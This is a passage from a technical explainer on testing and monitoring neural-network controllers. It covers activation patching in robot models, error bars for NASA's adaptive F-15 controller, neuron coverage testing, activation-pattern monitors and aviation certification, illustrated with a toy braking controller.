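The new method needed fewer features for the name and the image, but each of its features is a block of three numbers, so changing 20 blocks alters 60 numbers, more than changing 36 ordinary features does. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did about as well or better on this test. For location, changing one feature was enough to redirect the planned reach almost completely with either method.

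### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, patched much larger parts of robot models. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them step by step during a run with a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, they replaced activations in the last two layers of the action expert. Across 1,968 simulated runs, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one in 99.6% of the comparisons that weren't near ties. The robot completed the requested task in only 2.6% of the runs. The movements were closer to the recorded task in only 52% of comparisons for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

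The experiment was repeated with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. When activations from a block-stacking task were inserted, the arm moved toward the blocks in all 26 runs, even though the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl. With the two tasks swapped, it moved toward the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm never moved toward the wrong object without the inserted activations, and it did so in only one of 48 runs with random changes of the same size.

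When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, which explains why such robots fail when an object is moved slightly. But inserting activations so close to the output is nearly the same as replaying the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position anyway. Without the inserted activations, the robot went to the object's new position, so it could use what the camera showed.

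Grant and colleagues patched the part of π0.5 that handles images and language, using tasks where the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal. With an empty instruction, the robot succeeded in only 6% of runs. When they inserted activations recorded from that part of the model with the correct instruction, success rose to 80%, compared with 90% when the robot received the instruction normally. Completing the right task is stronger evidence that the activations carried the goal than a change in movement would be.

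Smaller interventions were much less reliable. Removing a single sparse autoencoder feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. The researchers think several features carry the same information, as in the language models where removing one unit changed very little.

π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction told it not to. A probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each language-capable model with over 99% accuracy. The information was therefore present, but it often had little influence on what the robot did.

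### What driving networks respond to

Early work on cars concentrated on what a steering network responds to in the camera image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues studied NVIDIA's PilotNet, which learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. They combined activations from several layers into a map that highlighted parts of the image, such as lane markings, road edges and other cars. Shifting the highlighted parts sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and much more than shifting only the background. This supports the map, but because they changed only the image, it doesn't show which units carried the information to the steering command.

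In *Words in Motion*, Tas and Wagner (2025) directly changed the activations of networks that predict how nearby road users will move. They took the difference between activations for opposite cases, such as fast and slow vehicles, and added it to the network's activations. The predicted movements changed accordingly and remained physically plausible. These networks forecast traffic but don't drive the car, so predicting a higher speed can't change the next camera image as driving faster would.

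The driving study by Jeon and colleagues used probes to read activations and found late predictions before collisions. An experiment closer to the braking in state B would change the activations that represent the gap while the network drives, then measure both the braking and the number of collisions over whole rollouts. Both measurements matter because the robot studies found that a strong change in activations can produce some of the intended movement while ruining the task.

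### Much less work on weight sensitivity

Nearly all of these experiments changed activations or inputs. Häon and colleagues used a unit's outgoing weights to work out which words it promotes, and the Sokoban researchers traced how weights extend a plan, but neither group measured how much a command changes when a weight changes. A likely reason is that researchers can change an activation during a run, see the effect on the robot's behaviour, and then restore it. Calculating a weight's effect over a whole run is harder because it also requires the machine's derivatives.

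The study of MolmoAct2 comes close to a sensitivity analysis of the weights, but it uses activations instead, so it can't identify which weights an engineer should change. It calculates how the probability of the recorded actions changes with each activation, then averages products of these gradients, as in the empirical Fisher. The researchers used the result to train features that preserve the information most relevant to the robot's actions.

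They also changed the weights indirectly, through the training data. They looked for training tokens associated with a feature for recovering from failure, such as trying again after a missed grasp. Leaving out fewer than 1.4% of the tokens during training removed this behaviour. The experiment shows which part of the training data taught the robot to recover, but leaving it out could have changed many different weights.

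## Testing and monitoring a controller with these measurements

In the early 2000s, a team at NASA used weight sensitivities to estimate how far to trust a neural network that helped fly an F-15 fighter. The aircraft's main controller relied on a model of the F-15 to decide how to move the control surfaces. If a surface broke, the aircraft would stop responding as the model predicted, and the network would learn to add a correction. Its weights could change during the flight, so tests on the ground couldn't settle how it would behave after damage.

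### Error bars for a flight controller

Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe software that calculates an error bar around the network's output while it runs. The true value should lie inside the bar with a probability of 95%. NASA called the software the Confidence Tool. It starts from the uncertainty of the network's weights, for which Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, give the usual formula:

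output variance = noise variance + gᵀA⁻¹g

Here g lists how sensitive the output is to each weight for the current input, and A⁻¹ is a table of how uncertain the weights are, singly and in pairs. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and a 95% bar extends about two standard deviations each way.

Suppose every weight and bias in the toy controller has an independent error of about 0.01. The second term is then 0.01² times the sum of the squared sensitivities. In state A the sensitivities that aren't zero are 2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the command has an error of about 0.022. In state B h3 is on, more weights affect the command, and the error is about 0.075. (Both figures count all twelve weights and biases, including the five that are zero.)

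In a trained network, the errors are neither equal nor independent, because the training data determine some weights much better than others. The calculation is easy for the F-15's network, which passes its inputs through fixed functions, multiplies the results together in various combinations, and outputs a weighted sum. Because the output is linear in the weights, g is the list of activations that the weights multiply, and the formula for the weights' contribution is exact.

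We can treat the toy controller the same way by fixing its hidden units and letting only the three outgoing weights vary. Suppose the recorded commands have random errors of 0.1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before training. The table gives the standard deviation of the command after training on different versions of the driving log.

| Records of state B in the log | State A | State B |
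|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With no short gaps in the log, the bar in state B extends about four units each way, correctly indicating that the network hasn't learned how hard to brake.

A single record shrinks the bar to a fourteenth of that width. Williams and colleagues prove that in networks of this kind, the total variance at any training example is less than twice the noise variance. They consider this a potentially important weakness, because the bar can be almost as narrow in a region with one example as in a region with thousands. The formula for the weights' contribution to the variance also doesn't use the recorded commands, so if the one record of state B showed a driver accelerating by mistake, the network would learn to accelerate, and the bar would be just as narrow.

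### The simulated failures

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried the tool in a flight simulator, at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. Partway through, there was a failure in one of the canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings. The pilot then moved the stick quickly back and forth, which made the failure apparent and caused the network to adapt. The band around the network's output was narrow before the failure and much wider just after it. Later stick movements still made the network adapt, but the band was much narrower by then.

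Gupta and Schumann compared three runs. With an undamaged aircraft, the network made small corrections, and its confidence dipped briefly while it adapted. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed after 1.5 seconds, at a different angle each time. The network made larger corrections, and the confidence bands were much wider. One jam brought the aircraft close to the limit of stability, and in that run the network's output oscillated widely with very low confidence.

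It isn't obvious why a failure should widen the band. If the noise level is fixed, new data can only reduce the weights' contribution to the variance on a given input. The band can still widen when the aircraft enters unfamiliar states, but a network that keeps learning also needs a way to discount old data. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the tool has two settings based on the noise in the aircraft's behaviour and in its sensors. These settings may serve that purpose.

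Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the band as a signal to stop and restart learning in flight. They also warn that the tool can't show whether the network's weights are the best available or only the best among similar ones. The band describes the uncertainty around the current solution, which may be poor.

These runs are encouraging, but there are very few of them, and neither team reports how often the true value fell inside the band. A narrow band also doesn't mean the network is helping. When Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly the canards responded in other simulations, the network clearly reduced the jolt from failures at one end of the range but made essentially no difference at the other.

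Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that NASA later tested the adaptive controller on a real F-15, including a test in which the aircraft abruptly became less stable in pitch. The network ran on a separate research processor, and the flight-critical processor had its own limits and safety monitors.

### Error bars for a network that has finished learning

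Most controllers' weights stay fixed during use, and their outputs aren't linear in all of those weights. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) adapts the idea to such networks. Its method, SCOD, uses the Fisher information to find the combinations of weight changes that most affect the outputs on the training data, and stores only these to keep the table small. On a new input, it measures how much the output could change under the remaining combinations, which the training data did little to constrain.

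The toy controller has such a direction. Lowering the x2-to-h3 weight to 0.4 and raising h3's bias to −0.4 leaves every command in the log unchanged. But if the car is 2 metres per second too slow and the gap is 10 metres too short, the same change moves the command from −3.2 to −2.8. We can't use the log to choose between the two versions, so a warning would be appropriate.

Sharma and colleagues report that SCOD detects unfamiliar inputs as well as existing methods or better, with less computation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) applies it to TaxiNet, a network for steering an aircraft along the ground. SCOD flags an image as a likely failure if the weight sensitivities for that image point in a very different direction from those seen in training. This is a reasonable guess, but the network can steer correctly on an unfamiliar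 image or incorrectly on a familiar one.

Units that are off cause a more dangerous mistake. Suppose faulty training had given h3 a bias of −4 instead of −1. In state B its total would be −1, so h3 would stay off and the sensitivities to its weights would all be zero. The car would accelerate with a command of 0.8 instead of braking. With independent errors of 0.01, the error bar on that command would be ±0.032, less than half as wide as the working controller's.

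### Coverage testing

Error bars help to judge outputs as they come. Before a controller goes on the road, an engineer also wants to know whether the tests have exercised all of it. Programmers have long measured the share of a program's code that their tests run, but this is nearly useless for a neural network, where almost any input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting units instead:

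neuron coverage = units that fire on at least one test input ÷ all units

In most of the systems examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. For the toy controller, tests in states A and C activate two-thirds of the units. Only h3 stays inactive, which in this case identifies the emergency that the tests left out.

DeepXplore also searches for new test inputs. It takes several networks trained for the same job and an input on which they agree, picks one network at random, and picks a unit that hasn't fired yet. For classifiers, it then changes the input to raise

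(the other networks' scores for the agreed answer) − λ₁ · (the chosen network's score for it) + λ₂ · (the unit's activation)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. The search follows the gradient with respect to the input and leaves the weights alone. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand.

Pei and colleagues applied this to 15 networks, three of which steered cars from camera images and had 844 to 1,560 units each. To keep the images realistic, they allowed only changes such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering a rectangle, or adding specks like dirt on the lens. For one scene, a network correctly output a left turn, but when the picture was slightly darker, it output a right turn into the guardrail.

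Across all 15 networks, the search found thousands of errors, averaging one a second on a laptop. Its inputs also reached about a third more coverage than the same number of random inputs. But the search looked for disagreement and coverage together, so the errors it found don't show that coverage is worth pursuing by itself. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

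Searching for disagreement between controllers can also miss faults they all share. The simplified controller without h3 disagrees with the full one in state B, so comparing them would expose the fault. If every controller in the comparison lacked a unit like h3, they would all accelerate in that state, and the search would miss the fault.

### Why high coverage proves little

Later studies were sceptical of coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs gave nearly 100% coverage, and reports further errors found after coverage was complete. The difference from the figure of under 10% is partly due to the number of inputs, and the network and the threshold for "firing" can also matter. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. Harel-Canada and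 colleagues also concluded in 2020 that coverage was a poor guide to the quality of a set of tests.

In the toy controller, for example, states B and C together make all three units fire, so two tests give full coverage. Coverage would still be full if h3's outgoing weight were −0.1 and the car hardly braked, because it depends only on whether each unit fires, not on the command. One test on an empty mountain road would cover h5, the unit that responds to both short gaps and steep descents, without testing how the car responds to traffic.

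A stricter measure, defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), is k-multisection coverage, which divides each unit's training range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. In the toy log, h3 is always 0 or 2, so with four sections the log reaches only the lowest and the highest. The same is true of h1 and h2, so coverage falls from 100% to 50%. The empty sections for h3 correspond to gaps that are about three to five metres too short, where braking begins. Boundary coverage instead counts activations outside the training range, such as an h3 of 4 when the gap is ten metres too short.

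Another group of measures uses pairs of units in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes sign-sign coverage, which checks whether a change of sign in one unit independently changes the sign of a unit in the next layer. States A and B show this for h3 and the command, since h1 and h2 stay the same while the car goes from accelerating to braking. This is closer to a causal test, but it needs many more test cases. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six such measures, and evaluates the measures on TaxiNet and image classifiers.

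Even these measures don't establish which command is right. Finding low coverage is still useful to an engineer, because the tests haven't checked the effect of any unit they never switched on. A target such as "95% of units" is less useful, since a test generator can meet it with inputs that no car would encounter.

### Watching for new activation patterns

Engineers can also monitor which units fire while the controller is running, as Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2019. The engineer first runs the training data through the network and stores every on-off pattern that the chosen units produce. In use, the monitor compares the current pattern with the stored ones and gives a warning if there is no match.

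The toy log contains the patterns 100, 101 and 010 for h1, h2 and h3, where 1 means on and 0 means off. If the car is too fast and the gap is also too short, the pattern is 011, which is not in the log. The monitor gives a warning, although the controller correctly brakes with a command of −2.4.

Large layers produce far more new patterns. A layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, and a log can contain only a tiny share of them. The usual remedy is to allow a few mismatches. If up to two units may differ, each stored pattern matches 2,081 patterns instead of one.

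The drawback is missed warnings. Suppose the log contained no short gaps, so the monitor has stored only the patterns 100 and 010. A test drive has 1,000 states. In 30 of them the gap is dangerously short (pattern 101), and in another 20 the car is exactly at its target speed on a clear road (pattern 000), which is also new but harmless.

| Mismatches allowed | Dangerous states detected | False alarms among the other 970 |
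|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.1% means about 20 false warnings in 100 seconds, probably in bursts, and drivers would soon ignore them. If the monitor allows a mismatch in one unit, it gives no warnings during the whole test drive, because the patterns 101 and 000 each differ from the stored pattern 100 in only one unit.

The result also depends on which units the monitor watches. If it watches h4, the unused copy of h3, as well, then a short gap changes two units at once, and the monitor gives a warning even with one mismatch allowed. Adding h4 restores the monitor's ability to detect the danger, even though h4 has no effect on the command. In a larger network, groups of units that fire together will likewise turn one change into several mismatches, so an engineer has to set the number allowed by testing and can't carry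 it over from another network.

On-off patterns also discard the size of each activation. A gap 40 metres too short gives pattern 101, which is already in the original log, so the monitor gives no warning while the command drops to −18.2. The error bar on the outgoing weights does widen, to about five times its width in state B. A monitor that stored each unit's range would also give a warning, because h3 would be at 19 and its highest value in the log is 2. But it would give one at seven metres too, where the controller is working properly, unless the engineer added a margin.

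For any of these monitors, the engineer should choose the threshold on one set of rollouts and measure both error rates on another. The rollouts should include what happens after the warning, since handing control to a driver or a backup changes the states that follow.

### What aviation certification asks for

In the NASA guidance *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) include sensitivity analysis among the checks on a network's design, and again among the later checks on the aircraft's stability and handling. For a network trained before flight, they also call for confirming that its weights stay fixed afterwards.

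Networks that learn in flight are much harder to approve. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civilian airspace. The FAA's software guidance at the time, DO-178B, advised developers to define their tests before writing any code. That is difficult when the finished weights depend on damage that hasn't happened yet. Jacklin suggested either requiring less of the adaptive controller or adding tools that monitor it in flight, such as the Confidence Tool.

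*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a research report for the FAA that doesn't represent its policy, identifies an underlying conflict between adaptive systems and safety assurance, which assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system goes into operation. A monitor can limit the harm when that assumption fails, but it gives its warning when the aircraft is already flying.

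The required reliability is also far higher than the simulations tested. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion for a system without a backup. A 95% error bar misses the true value one time in twenty even when all its assumptions hold. Widening it to about six standard deviations would reduce the misses to one in a billion only if the errors followed a bell curve that far from the centre, which a handful of simulated failures can't establish.
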